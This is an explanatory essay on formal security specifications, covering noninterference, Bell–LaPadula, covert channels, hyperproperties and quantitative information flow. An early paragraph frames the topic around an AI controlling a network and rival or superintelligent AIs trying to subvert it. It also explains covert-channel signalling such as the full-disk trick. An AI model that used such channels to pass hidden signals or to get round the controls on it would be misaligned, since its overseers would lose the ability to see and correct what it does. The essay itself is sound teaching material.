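# Can the security of a whole computer network be captured in a formal specification?

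## What is a formal specification of security, and what would make one complete?

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours a system may and may not show. Engineers write one so that they can prove mathematically that a program or processor conforms to it. A proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The idea grew out of work in the late 1960s on giving programs a mathematical meaning. Since the 1970s, security researchers have hoped to use it against attackers, who look for inputs that testers missed.

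Formal methods have had real successes with single components, such as operating-system kernels and encryption libraries, but less success with networks. In 2015 the US National Science Foundation brought 44 specialists together for a workshop. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) lists first among its open problems how to specify and ensure the security of a whole system, not just its parts.

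The question also bears on AI. Suppose an AI system that controlled a large network could write down everything the network's security required and prove that the network complied. A rival AI built later, however capable, might find no way in. But if every specification leaves out something an attacker can use, the rival still has a gap to look for. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* is an essay on keeping attackers from taking over AI systems. It says that formal verification, meaning proof that a system meets its specification, may be the strongest protection against superintelligent systems whose plans nobody can foresee, but that people sometimes find they overlooked a whole dimension of what the specification should have required. The AI controlling the network would have a great deal to formalize, but it would start in the same place as the owner of an ordinary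 office server.

### A file server with two users

Suppose a computer stores documents for two people, Alice and Bob. Each owns some of the files, and Bob wants to read Alice's. According to *Formal Methods for Security* (Basin, 2021), proving such a system secure requires a precise description of the system, the adversarial environment it runs in, and the properties it should have.

The model is a mathematical description of the system that represents the program, the machine and their surroundings. A proof applies only to the model. The file server needs only a small model, with a table that gives the owner and contents of each file *f*, and two kinds of request. In read(*u*, *f*), user *u* asks for file *f*, and the server sends the contents if *u* is the owner and a refusal otherwise. In write(*u*, *f*, *c*), user *u* asks to replace the contents of *f* with *c*, and the server does so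 only if *u* is the owner. A trace is one complete run of the server, written as a sequence of such events.

The attacker model lists what an attacker can observe, send, change and compute. Here Bob can send any requests, in any number and order, but only under his own name. He can also see the replies to his own requests and compute whatever he wants from them, but he can do nothing else.

As for the properties, security specialists usually sort them under three words. Confidentiality means that nobody learns information without authorization, integrity that nobody changes data without authorization, and availability that nobody interferes with other people's access to what they have a right to use. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel known for its security proofs, use the words in roughly this way. For the file server they might become:

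- Confidentiality: in every trace, whenever the server sends the contents of *f* to a user *u*, *u* is the owner of *f*.
- Integrity: in every trace, whenever the contents of *f* change, the change comes from a write request by the owner of *f*.
- Availability: in every trace, whenever the owner of *f* asks to read it, the server sends the contents within one second.

These lines are the specification. People want the third, availability, because a server that refused every request would satisfy the first two. It needs a time limit because, as Basin points out, knowing that a server will respond eventually is not much help. The model above has no clock, so the availability line is neither true nor false of it until someone adds one. The choice of model therefore limits what a specification can require.

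The proof of confidentiality is short. The server sends contents only in a read step, and only after checking that the requester is the owner. A trace is a chain of such steps, so the requirement holds in every trace, whatever its length. The same argument with writes in place of reads proves integrity. Nobody has to list Bob's possible attacks, because the traces already include every sequence of requests he could make, even those nobody has thought of yet. This is the method's main attraction. Chong and colleagues describe it as security against "all possible attacks (up to modeling assumptions)", and the guarantee depends heavily on those assumptions.

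### What a checked proof establishes

Proofs about real programs can run to millions of lines, far too many for a person to check, so a program called a proof checker checks them instead. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) uses the term "formal proof" only for a proof that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a proof checker with a small core, the kernel, that only checks proofs. According to the Lean manual, this means that bugs in the much larger tools that search for proofs cannot make a false theorem pass.

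So nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, human or machine. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds: the statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

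Proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of these bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and elsewhere, after AI models became good at finding them. He responded by building a checker that comes with a proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false theorem. The community ran it on the Riemann proof. The developers of seL4, who use a different checker, advise anyone worried about the seL4 proofs to worry about the assumptions instead.

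It is harder to settle whether the statement is the right one. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, its developers write, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more). The lines look fine, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A statement that errs the other way, by requiring too little, does more harm, because it can be proved and nothing looks wrong. A milder mismatch occurred in October 2026, when OpenAI released 290 theorems with accompanying Lean code. In around 38 cases, according to Xena, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper, though OpenAI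 had not claimed that it did.

Security has no agreed definition, whereas number theorists agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is. Chong and colleagues conclude that no single set of guarantees is the right one, since what people need may depend on the application and where they deploy it. Even an existing specification can be hard to understand. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of security proofs, that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

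A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to be true of the real system. It includes the specification, the model, the attacker model and the checker. For seL4, *What the Proofs Assume* lists the rest, including about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as the model predicts, and the absence of misbehaving devices with direct access to memory. The developers know of no case since 2009 in which the verified code departed from its specification, but over the same years they found small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume is correct.

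A trusted base can be much smaller than the proof that depends on it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs fill about 6.5 million lines, which a machine checks. They depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people still have to get right.

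### What people mean by "secure"

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three readings of the word. A system may withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or every attack that is feasible for an attacker with stated powers to compute and observe. The file server could satisfy the first reading by luck, if Bob never tries anything. To satisfy the second, it would have to withstand a Bob who bribes the administrator, steals the machine or exploits some physical effect that nobody has noticed yet. The proof above shows that the server satisfies the third, for Bob as the attacker model describes him.

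Academics mostly mean the third reading, but other people tend to hear the second. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found that Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" and "bug free", although the project's own website explained why the proofs don't guarantee this.

A longer or cleverer proof would not close this gap, because a proof only shows what follows from a model. People have to examine the real computers to find out whether they match the model. Murray and van Oorschot illustrate this with row-hammer, an attack in which a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that the values in neighbouring cells change. If an attacker used it against a verified system, the theorem would remain true, because it describes a model in which only a write to a cell can change that cell.

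### How a specification falls short

An omitted property is a requirement that people care about but the specification does not state. The confidentiality line for the file server covers the contents of files but not their names. Suppose the server sends one kind of refusal for a file that belongs to someone else and another for a file that does not exist. If Bob asks for "Alice resignation letter" and gets the first kind, he learns that the file exists, even though the server has fully met its specification. Someone could add a line about names, then one about sizes, then one about dates. Researchers often prefer a broader requirement called noninterference, under which nothing Alice does affects what Bob can observe, but somebody still has to think of including it. Basin notes that tools which search for counterexamples can help people catch a requirement they wrote down wrongly. These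 tools do not help people notice that a requirement is missing.

An omitted behaviour is something that the real system or attacker can do but that is missing from the model. Basin gives an example that applies to the file server. Controls on network access do not stop an attacker in the room from removing the disk and reading it elsewhere, including deleted files. No trace in the model contains the event "Bob removes the disk", so the proof does not cover this attack.

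Other omissions are much harder to see. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team completed a proof that seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between programs that it should keep apart. The team warned in print that the theorem might still hold despite an obvious leak if someone moved the kernel to a new machine with extra registers (small stores inside the processor) and the kernel failed to clear them when switching between programs. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a leak within a month of the team writing this, on the platform that the team had verified. Part of the processor's state kept its value when the kernel switched programs, and one program could conceivably use it to signal to another. The kernel never used that state, so the model of the hardware did not include it.

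A false assumption is a stated condition of the proof that does not hold where people use the system. In the attacker model, Bob sends requests only under his own name. If Alice's password is her dog's name and Bob knows it, he can send requests as Alice, and the guarantee no longer holds. Murray and van Oorschot sort conditions partly by who can control them. The system's operator controls some. For example, seL4's information-flow theorem assumes that the kernel does not pass on interrupts, the signals devices send to get the processor's attention, so an operator who needs interrupts cannot rely on the theorem. Nobody controls the attacker, and people writing a proof may be tempted to assume a weak one because that makes the proof easier. Other conditions are beliefs about the world, such as the belief that hardware performs as specified.

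The line between omitted behaviours and false assumptions is not sharp. Row-hammer makes seL4's written assumption about hardware false, but for a proof with no stated assumption about hardware, it would be an omitted behaviour. The difference matters in practice because people can check a written assumption. Sometimes they already know it is false. For example, seL4's confidentiality proof assumes that the model captures every relevant channel through which information can leak, and the developers state that it does not.

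A complete specification would have none of these faults. It would state every security requirement that people care about, its model would include everything that the real system and real attackers can do, and its conditions would hold wherever people used the system. (Logicians use "complete" differently, to describe a formal system that can prove every truth it can express.) Taken literally, the requirement for the model is absurd, because the model would have to describe the whole physical world. In practice, a model has to match reality only where a difference would affect the property being specified.

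Nobody can judge whether a model leaves out too much until the property to be proved is stated exactly. Murray and van Oorschot give an example from ARM processors. For certain instructions, the manufacturer's manual leaves a result unknown and lets it vary over time. Researchers proved that programs were isolated from one another using a model that treats that result as a single fixed value. This is almost certainly wrong about every real ARM chip, but it is probably harmless for that proof, because under the manual's rules such a result must not reveal anything the program could not have obtained anyway. Someone who used the same model to try to prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value would very likely succeed, but the theorem would be worthless.

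## How are confidentiality and integrity written as mathematics?

The most influential early specification of confidentiality was based on how the American military handled paper documents. Documents have levels, from unclassified to top secret, people have clearances, and nobody may read a document above their clearance. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation expressed these rules mathematically for computers, with the operating system Multics in mind.

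### The Bell–LaPadula rules and System Z

A state in the Bell–LaPadula model records the level of every user and every file, and who currently has what kind of access to what. A state counts as secure if every current access obeys two main rules (a third consults a table of individual permissions, rather like the file server's table of owners):

- No reading up: a user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's level.
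- No writing down: a program working at some level may write only to files at that level or above.

The second rule exists because of Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly working for their author. If a general runs one, it can read everything the general can read. Without the second rule, it could then copy a secret file into an unclassified one that its author can read.

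In this model, a system is secure if every state it can reach is secure. By Bell and LaPadula's "Basic Security Theorem", a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and no step adds or keeps an access that breaks the rules. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean argued that the theorem is not evidence that the model captures what security is, as some people had thought. He reversed the second rule, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files such as, in his example, the Washington Post, and showed that the same theorem could still be proved. He concluded that the theorem was "a property of state indexing, not of security", because it would hold for almost any definition of a secure state.

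Two years later, *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) described a system called Z with only one kind of action. When a user requests access to a file, Z lowers every user and file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the table and grants the access. After the first request nothing is classified any more, so no access can break either rule. Every state Z reaches is therefore secure by the formal definition, even though anyone can read everything.

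Some defenders of the model replied that everybody understood that levels stay fixed while a file is in use. McLean answered that the published model contained no such requirement, that one of its own sample operations broke it, and that a system without such changes would be too confining to use. Others replied that the sample operations, written for Multics, were part of the definition and would never behave like Z. But Bell and LaPadula had presented them as one solution among many. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, noticed that the sample operation for changing a file's level refuses to let an untrusted program lower it. Rushby calls this refusal "utterly essential" to any real security. Bell and LaPadula evidently wanted it, since they built it into the operation, but they omitted it from their formal definition.

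McLean argued that no definition of security based only on states can work, because how the system reached a state also matters. He proposed a list of conditions on each step, but was not confident that it was adequate. He suggested that there may be several concepts of security with only a family resemblance to one another, and that people should work out the right one for each application.

### A full disk as a signal

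A ban on lowering levels would rule out System Z, but it would not have prevented the leak that Jonathan Millen describes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. Millen had just proved that an experimental secure kernel for a minicomputer satisfied the Bell–LaPadula model. At a meeting at MITRE, the kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, explained how a program at a high level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota.

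*Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), an internal bulletin of the Multics project, describes a version of the trick. A secret program and a public program share a disk that has one free record, or unit of storage, left. The secret program takes the record to send a 1 and leaves it free to send a 0. The public program then requests a record and reads "disk full" as a 1 and a successful request as a 0. One bit has passed from secret to public, even though the secret program wrote only to a file at its own level and the public program read nothing above its own level, as the rules require. The two programs can then free the space and repeat this for the next bit.

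This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it to. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, cites the official definition: a channel that lets a program transfer information in a way that violates the system's security policy. The policy therefore partly determines which channels are covert. If the policy allows the secret program to send messages to the public one, sending them through the full disk doesn't violate it, so the disk is not a covert channel.

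Even a slow covert channel can leak a valuable secret. Millen points out that the most valuable secret on a machine may be a 512-bit encryption key, which takes less than nine minutes to leak at one bit per second. The US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Some channels are much faster. According to *Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, students who build such a channel in a simple Bell–LaPadula system can send the whole of *Moby Dick* through it in a few seconds. Millen also reports that when people at a workshop wondered whether anyone had really tried to exploit covert channels, Bob Morris said that someone had.

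The Bell–LaPadula rules don't cover the disk channel because they control access only to things that have labels, such as files, and the fact that the disk is full has no label. Engineers can fix this particular channel by giving each program its own share of the disk, but there may be others. Loepere describes how the Multics team looked for them. Several people who knew the system well shut themselves in a room, proposed ways to misuse each of its mechanisms, and harshly criticized each other's ideas. This method may find many channels, but it doesn't show that it has found them all.

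### Noninterference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition of confidentiality that compares what the public user sees when the secret user is active with what the public user would have seen if the secret user had done nothing. If the two never differ, no channel runs from the secret user to the public user. This rules out even channels nobody has thought of, so the definition doesn't need a list of them.

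Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the definition in a form that later work often follows. The system is a state machine. It has a set of states, including a starting state *s*₀, and a set of actions, each of which belongs to some user. Two functions describe how it works:

- step(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when someone performs action *a* in state *s*.
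- output(*s*, *a*) is the reply to that action.

From step one can define run(*s*, *α*), the state that the machine reaches from *s* after a whole sequence of actions *α*. With just one secret user and one public user, let purge(*α*) be the same sequence with all the secret user's actions deleted and everything else left in order. The system has noninterference if, for every sequence *α* and every action *a* of the public user,

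output(run(*s*₀, *α*), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(*α*)), *a*).

Rushby suggests thinking of *a* as an experiment the public user performs to find out what has happened so far. The equation requires every such experiment to give the same result as if the secret user had never used the machine. With more users, the policy lists who may affect whom, and purge deletes the actions of everyone who may not affect the user making the observation.

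The shared disk fails this test. Let *α* be the single action "the secret user takes the last free record" and let *a* be "the public user asks for a record". The output on the left-hand side is "disk full", but on the right purge(*α*) is empty, so the record is still free and the public user gets it. The file server fails the same test because its two kinds of refusal let Bob learn whether Alice had created a file with a given name, so the specification doesn't need a separate rule about file names.

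### Checking single steps instead of whole runs

One counterexample is enough to show that a system lacks noninterference, but to prove that a system has it one must cover infinitely many sequences. In a second paper, Goguen and Meseguer introduced a technique called unwinding, which reduces the job to checking single steps. The person doing the proof first chooses a relation *s* ~ *t*, meaning that states *s* and *t* look the same to the public user. (It must be an equivalence relation, so that if *s* looks like *t* and *t* looks like *u*, then *s* looks like *u*.) Three conditions then have to hold:

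1. Output consistency: if *s* ~ *t*, every action by the public user gets the same output in *s* as in *t*.
2. Local respect: if *a* is an action by the secret user, then *s* ~ step(*s*, *a*).
3. Step consistency: if *s* ~ *t*, then step(*s*, *a*) ~ step(*t*, *a*) for every action *a*.

To see why these conditions are enough, imagine two copies of the machine that start in the same state, and so look the same to the public user. The first performs *α* and the second performs purge(*α*). Take the actions of *α* one by one. If the next action is the public user's, both copies perform it, and by step consistency they still look the same. If it is the secret user's, only the first copy performs it. By local respect, its new state looks like its old one, and so like the second copy's state. By induction, the copies still look the same at the end of *α*. By output consistency, the public user's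 next action then has the same output in both copies, which is the equation above.

On the shared disk, no choice of relation satisfies all three conditions. If one record is free and the secret user takes it, the public user's request gets a different reply than it would have before. Output consistency therefore requires the states before and after to look different to the public user, but local respect requires them to look the same.

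Suppose each user has a fixed quota, and the two quotas together do not exceed the size of the disk. The public user's request then succeeds exactly when the public user has some quota left. We say two states look the same if the public user's files and remaining quota are the same in both. Replies to the public user depend only on these, the secret user's actions change neither, and the public user's own actions change them in the same way in both states. All three conditions hold, so the disk with quotas has noninterference. If an administrator sets quotas that add up to more than the size of the disk, the proof fails, because the disk can fill up while the public user still has quota left.

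Rushby proves that a suitable relation exists for every system that has noninterference, but finding it may take ingenuity. Millen complains that people who could not find the best relation got reports of flows that did not exist.

Rushby also shows when access rules of the Bell–LaPadula kind guarantee noninterference. Levels must stay fixed, a user's replies must depend only on stored values that the user may read, and a user's actions may change only values that the user may write, using only values that the user may read. The rules must also cover everything the machine stores, including its own bookkeeping, such as the count of free records. Once that count has a label, the leak breaks the rules. If the label is secret, the public user's reply depends on a value that user may not read, and if it is public, the secret user changes a value that user may not write.

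### What noninterference still leaves out

The definition needs no list of channels, but it depends on the model including everything the public user can see. In the proof for the disk with quotas, the reply to a request was simply "yes" or "no". Loepere describes a system in which users can also find out which record they received. If the machine hands out records in order, the public user can ask for one, wait, and ask for another. A gap between their record numbers shows that the secret user took a record in between. The proof does not cover a machine that works this way, because the model omits the record number. The model also omits the time a reply takes, which a public user can observe.

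The equation also misses secrets that were on the machine when it started, because it deletes only the secret user's actions. Suppose the disk holds a secret file at the start, and the machine sends it to any public user who asks. The output is the same on both sides of the equation, so the machine passes. Later definitions deal with this by also comparing different starting states. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, describes a version of unwinding that does this. It begins with two states that may contain different secrets but that the attacker cannot tell apart, and shows that the attacker still cannot tell them apart at the end.

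The definition is too strict in one respect, because it forbids every flow from secret to public, even permitted releases such as publishing a report that an official has cleared.

### Why one trace at a time is not enough

The access rules and noninterference also differ in the evidence needed to show a violation. If the file server sends Alice's file to Bob, the trace of that run alone shows the violation. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a trace property. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set.

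Noninterference, by contrast, cannot be judged from a single trace. Suppose the secret user fills the disk and the public user gets the reply "disk full". A machine that always gives that reply could produce the same trace, and it would leak nothing, because nobody learns anything from a reply that never varies. The trace in which the secret user does nothing and the public user gets a record is also harmless by itself. There is a leak only because one machine can produce both traces.

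The argument works for any leaky machine. For each of its traces, someone could build a harmless machine that gives the public user the same replies in the same order, regardless of what the secret user does. If a set of acceptable traces contains all the traces of every harmless machine, it therefore also contains every trace of the leaky one, so the leaky machine counts as acceptable too.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word hyperproperty for a requirement on a system's whole set of traces. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, one set for each acceptable system. Written as a hyperproperty, noninterference requires that for every trace of the system, the system also has a trace in which the secret user does nothing and the public user's events are the same.

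If a system is modelled as a set of traces, every requirement on it is a hyperproperty by definition. Clarkson and Schneider looked for security policies that could not be expressed as hyperproperties and found none, though they left open whether another way of modelling systems would produce one. So the notation does not seem to prevent a complete specification. People still have to decide what to require and what the traces should record. Proving that a system meets the specification is also a problem, because Clarkson and Schneider had a method for only some hyperproperties.

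Hyperproperties also cause a problem for refinement, a common way of building software. Engineers often start from an abstract design and add detail step by step, allowing only behaviours that the design allowed. Refinement can never break a trace property, because it only removes traces, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a design that allows a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the design satisfies a requirement that they not depend on it. If a programmer then makes the program always print the secret bit, the design still permits every run, but the program reveals the secret. Some stricter requirements avoid this problem. Under them, any two runs that start out looking the same to the public user must continue to look the same. Removing runs cannot break such a requirement,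 since it only leaves fewer pairs to compare.

Many popular tools check one trace at a time. One example is TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems that comes with tools for checking the descriptions. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) explains that any property TLA+ checks must be true of each behaviour of the system individually. This leaves out, for example, the requirement that a phone's energy-saving mode never use more power than its normal mode for the same sequence of actions. Refuting it takes two runs, one in each mode. Requirements that compare runs in this way are hyperproperties, which Wayne says cover a great many security properties.

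One way round this, which Wayne mentions, is self-composition, in which the user describes a system made of two copies of the original and checks the pair as if it were one. For the disk, one copy would perform *α*, the other purge(*α*), and the tool would check that the public user's replies always match. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and their co-authors (2014) addressed the problem more directly with HyperLTL, a logic in which one formula can refer to several traces at once, and built a prototype checker for part of it. But the user has to know that the property needs this treatment. A person who gives a trace-by-trace tool the Bell–LaPadula rules and the shared disk will get a correct report that the rules hold, but the tool will not have checked whether the public user's replies match.

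### Integrity as the mirror image

In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the Bell–LaPadula rules to protect integrity. In his model, levels represent how trustworthy something is, and the danger is that bad data will flow upwards. A program may read only data at its own level or above, and may write only to its own level or below. A payroll program, for instance, must not read figures from a file that anyone can edit.

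Barthe treats confidentiality and integrity as two instances of noninterference. Confidentiality requires that secret actions not affect public outputs, and integrity requires that untrusted actions not affect trusted outputs. Both use the same equation and unwinding proof, with the untrusted user taking the place of the secret one for integrity.

Covert channels carry over to integrity as well. Gligor describes an accounts program that prints company cheques and runs at a high integrity level but contains unverified code. A Trojan horse in that code could legally send a message down to a less trusted user's program, since trusted data may flow downwards. The user's program may not write back, but it can signal by filling and emptying a disk. The Trojan horse reads these signals, which lets the less trusted user decide who gets a cheque.

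### Clark and Wilson's stock count

Noninterference can keep untrusted people from influencing the accounts, but it doesn't stop a trusted clerk from typing 4,000 instead of 400, or from stealing. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing such errors and theft than about secrecy. Their aim, quoted in Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity*, covers every user of the system, "even if authorized".

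Their model rests on two ideas from bookkeeping. The first is that users can change important data only through approved procedures, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. In a stock system, "valid" might mean that the opening stock plus deliveries minus sales equals the closing stock, so a procedure that records a sale has to lower the stock by the same amount. The second is separation of duty. One person orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays, so that no one can carry out a fraud alone. The computer keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and refuses everything else.

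Much of this fits in a formal specification. One can prove that each procedure preserves validity and that nobody can bypass the list. But the records can be consistent with each other and still not match the stock. If someone carries ten printers out of the warehouse at night, no procedure runs and the records don't change. According to the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, Clark and Wilson's point is that a company mostly wants its data to be a true picture of reality, and it can check this by counting the actual stock and money. A workshop report on the model from NIST, the US standards institute, includes a working group paper by Wilson on the "Correspondence of a System to Reality".

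If the model included the warehouse, with events for deliveries and thefts, one could state the requirement "the recorded stock equals the real stock", but not prove it, because a theft changes the real stock without updating the computer's record. A specification can require a monthly count signed by two people. The proof then has to assume that these people, whom the computer does not control, count correctly and do not collude.

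### Availability

The shared disk also causes a small failure of availability, because the secret user took a record that the public user needed. Fixed quotas prevent both this failure and the leak. But a machine that refuses every request satisfies noninterference, just as it satisfied the file server's first two requirements, so the specification has to require service separately.

Clarkson and Schneider write guaranteed service as a trace property, in which every request eventually gets a response. A requirement on average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because the acceptable delay in one run depends on the delays in all the others. TLA+ can express "eventually" but, as Wayne notes, not real time, so it cannot directly express the file server's one-second limit.

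Proofs of such requirements need assumptions that the confidentiality proof for the file server does not need. That proof holds however slow the processor is and however many requests Bob sends, because a server that never replies does not send Alice's files to anyone. But a proof that Alice gets her file within a second fails if Bob can put a million requests ahead of hers, if the disk breaks or if somebody cuts the cable. One can therefore prove only that Alice gets her file in time if the hardware works and no more than a certain number of requests arrive per second.

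Designers can make such conditions true within a single computer. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015) covers small operating-system kernels, used in aircraft among other places, that divide one machine into sealed compartments. In the strictest kind, each compartment gets a fixed amount of memory at the start and runs on the processor according to a fixed timetable. Designers can therefore check in advance that every task will get enough time. However, this wastes memory, because a compartment that runs short cannot use what another leaves unused.

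A server on the internet has no such timetable for incoming traffic. Attackers who control enough machines can fill the cable leading to it, and Alice's request may then never reach the program that was proved to answer it. The specification can guarantee her a reply only if it assumes a limit on how much traffic an attacker can send, and the server cannot enforce that limit.

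## How can a specification let some information out without letting out too much?

Most useful systems violate noninterference, the requirement that a secret make no difference to what an outsider can observe. When a cash machine rejects a PIN, the person at the keypad learns that the real PIN is some other number. An encrypted message depends on the original text, yet people send it over lines that outsiders can read. *Declassification*, a survey by Sabelfeld and Sands, also cites statistics offices that publish averages of secret figures and shops that release a digital product once the customer has paid.

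Declassification is the deliberate, permitted release of secret information. A specification that allows it has to accept a cash machine that replies "wrong PIN" but reject one that displays the right PIN. One way to do this is to limit how much information is released.

### How much one guess reveals

Suppose a bank picks four-digit PINs at random, so that all 10,000 are equally likely, and a thief with a stolen card tries one. In 2002 Clark, Hunt and Malacaria measured leaks of this kind with Claude Shannon's theory of information, which counts how many bits of uncertainty an observation removes on average. If the guess is right, the thief learns the whole PIN, which is worth log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If it is wrong, the thief has ruled out one PIN in 10,000, which is worth about 0.00014 bits. The average is

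(1/10,000) × 13.3 + (9,999/10,000) × 0.00014 ≈ 0.0015 bits.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argued that such averages give poor guarantees against an attacker who gets one try at guessing the secret. For example, two programs might each handle a random 64-bit key. The first publishes the whole key if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise publishes nothing. The second always publishes the last eight bits. By Shannon's measure they leak about the same amount, 8.2 bits and 8 bits. But an attacker who runs the first program learns the whole key one time in eight, while one who runs the second has about a one in 72 quadrillion chance of guessing it.

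Smith proposed measuring the attacker's chance of guessing correctly. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises that chance. Before the thief tries a PIN, the best possible guess is right 1 time in 10,000. The thief then tries one PIN, sees the reply and names a PIN as a final guess. The thief succeeds if the PIN tried was right (1 in 10,000) or if it was wrong and the final guess is right (another 1 in 10,000). The chance has doubled to 2 in 10,000, so the leak is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

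If the bank's specification allowed each reply to leak at most 0.01 bits, the cash machine would comply by Shannon's measure but leak 100 times the limit by Smith's, so the choice of measure is part of the specification. A third measure is the average number of guesses an attacker would need to find the secret. The table compares a reply to one guess with a reply that reveals whether the PIN is even.

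| | Reply to one guess | Whether the PIN is even |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 0.0015 bits | 1 bit |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average guesses still needed (5,000.5 at first) | about 4,999.5 | 2,500.5 |

The two replies are equally useful to a thief with one guess left, but the second is far more useful to one who can keep guessing.

Researchers have since generalized min-entropy leakage to "g-leakage", in which the specification's writer also supplies a function *g* that scores each possible guess by its value to the attacker. According to *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), this covers a wide variety of attacks. For example, one function might give full marks if any of three guesses is right, and another might do so if the guess is nearly right. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes a "miracle" theorem,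 which says that for any scoring function, the leak is at most the largest min-entropy leak the system could have across all distributions of secrets. A reply with two possible values can leak at most 1 bit of min-entropy, so one PIN check can at most double the attacker's expected score.

Even a correct limit on leakage may be a poor measure of safety. Suppose customers choose their own PINs, and one in ten picks 1234 and one in twenty picks 0000. One try then raises the thief's chance of guessing the PIN from 10% to 15%. This leaks only 0.6 bits, less than before, though the thief is much more likely to succeed. The number of tries matters too. With random PINs, a thief has 3 chances in 10,000 if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, but will eventually find the PIN if the machine never keeps it.

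### What, who, where and when

A limit on the amount also leaves open which information comes out. Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by four questions:

- What may come out? A company might release the average salary but no individual ones.
- Who controls the release? It might be only the owner of the data.
- Where in the system may it happen? Perhaps only in the encryption program.
- When may it happen? A software company might release a key only after payment.

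A policy that answers only one of these questions can be dangerous. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop reveal at most four digits of a customer's card number per purchase, for its records. It limits what may be released but not who chooses the digits, so an attacker who can choose them can learn a 16-digit number in four purchases.

Sabelfeld and Sands also propose some sanity checks for any definition of permitted release. If a program releases nothing deliberately, the definition should amount to noninterference. Permitting a further release should never make a secure program insecure. Rewriting a part of the program that releases nothing, without changing what it does, should not affect whether the program counts as secure. A useless definition can pass all three checks. Suppose a definition counts a program as secure if any two runs either look the same to the public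 or include at least one deliberate release. A program could publish one harmless fact with permission, then print every secret it holds, and still count as secure. Sabelfeld and Sands therefore add a fourth check, that a permitted release must not hide other leaks.

### Publishing an average salary

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give an example of how a permitted release can go wrong. A program is allowed to publish the average of the secret salaries *h*₁, …, *hₙ*. A dishonest version of the program could first overwrite every salary with *h*₁. The average would then equal *h*₁, so the program would publish one person's salary even though the only instruction that released anything was the permitted one.

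Their remedy, delimited release, takes the permitted expression to mean its value at the start, before the program has changed anything. Suppose two starting states agree on all public information and also on the average salary. The program must then publish the same thing in both. Noninterference would require this even when the averages differed. If *M* and *M′* are the starting states and *e* is the permitted expression, the requirement is

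if public(*M*) = public(*M′*) and *e*(*M*) = *e*(*M′*), then output(*M*) = output(*M′*).

Suppose Ann earns 40,000 and Ben earns 60,000 in one state, and their salaries are swapped in another. The average is 50,000 in both states, and the honest program publishes 50,000 in both. The dishonest program fails because it copies Ann's salary, and so publishes 40,000 in the first state and 60,000 in the second.

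The same requirement prevents a program from leaking a secret one comparison at a time. An electronic wallet has to reveal whether its balance covers the price of an item. A malicious program could set its own prices, first 512, then 256 and so on down to 1, and subtract each price from the balance if the balance covers it. After ten comparisons, it would know any balance below 1,024. Delimited release permits only the comparison with the price at the start, so this program also violates the requirement.

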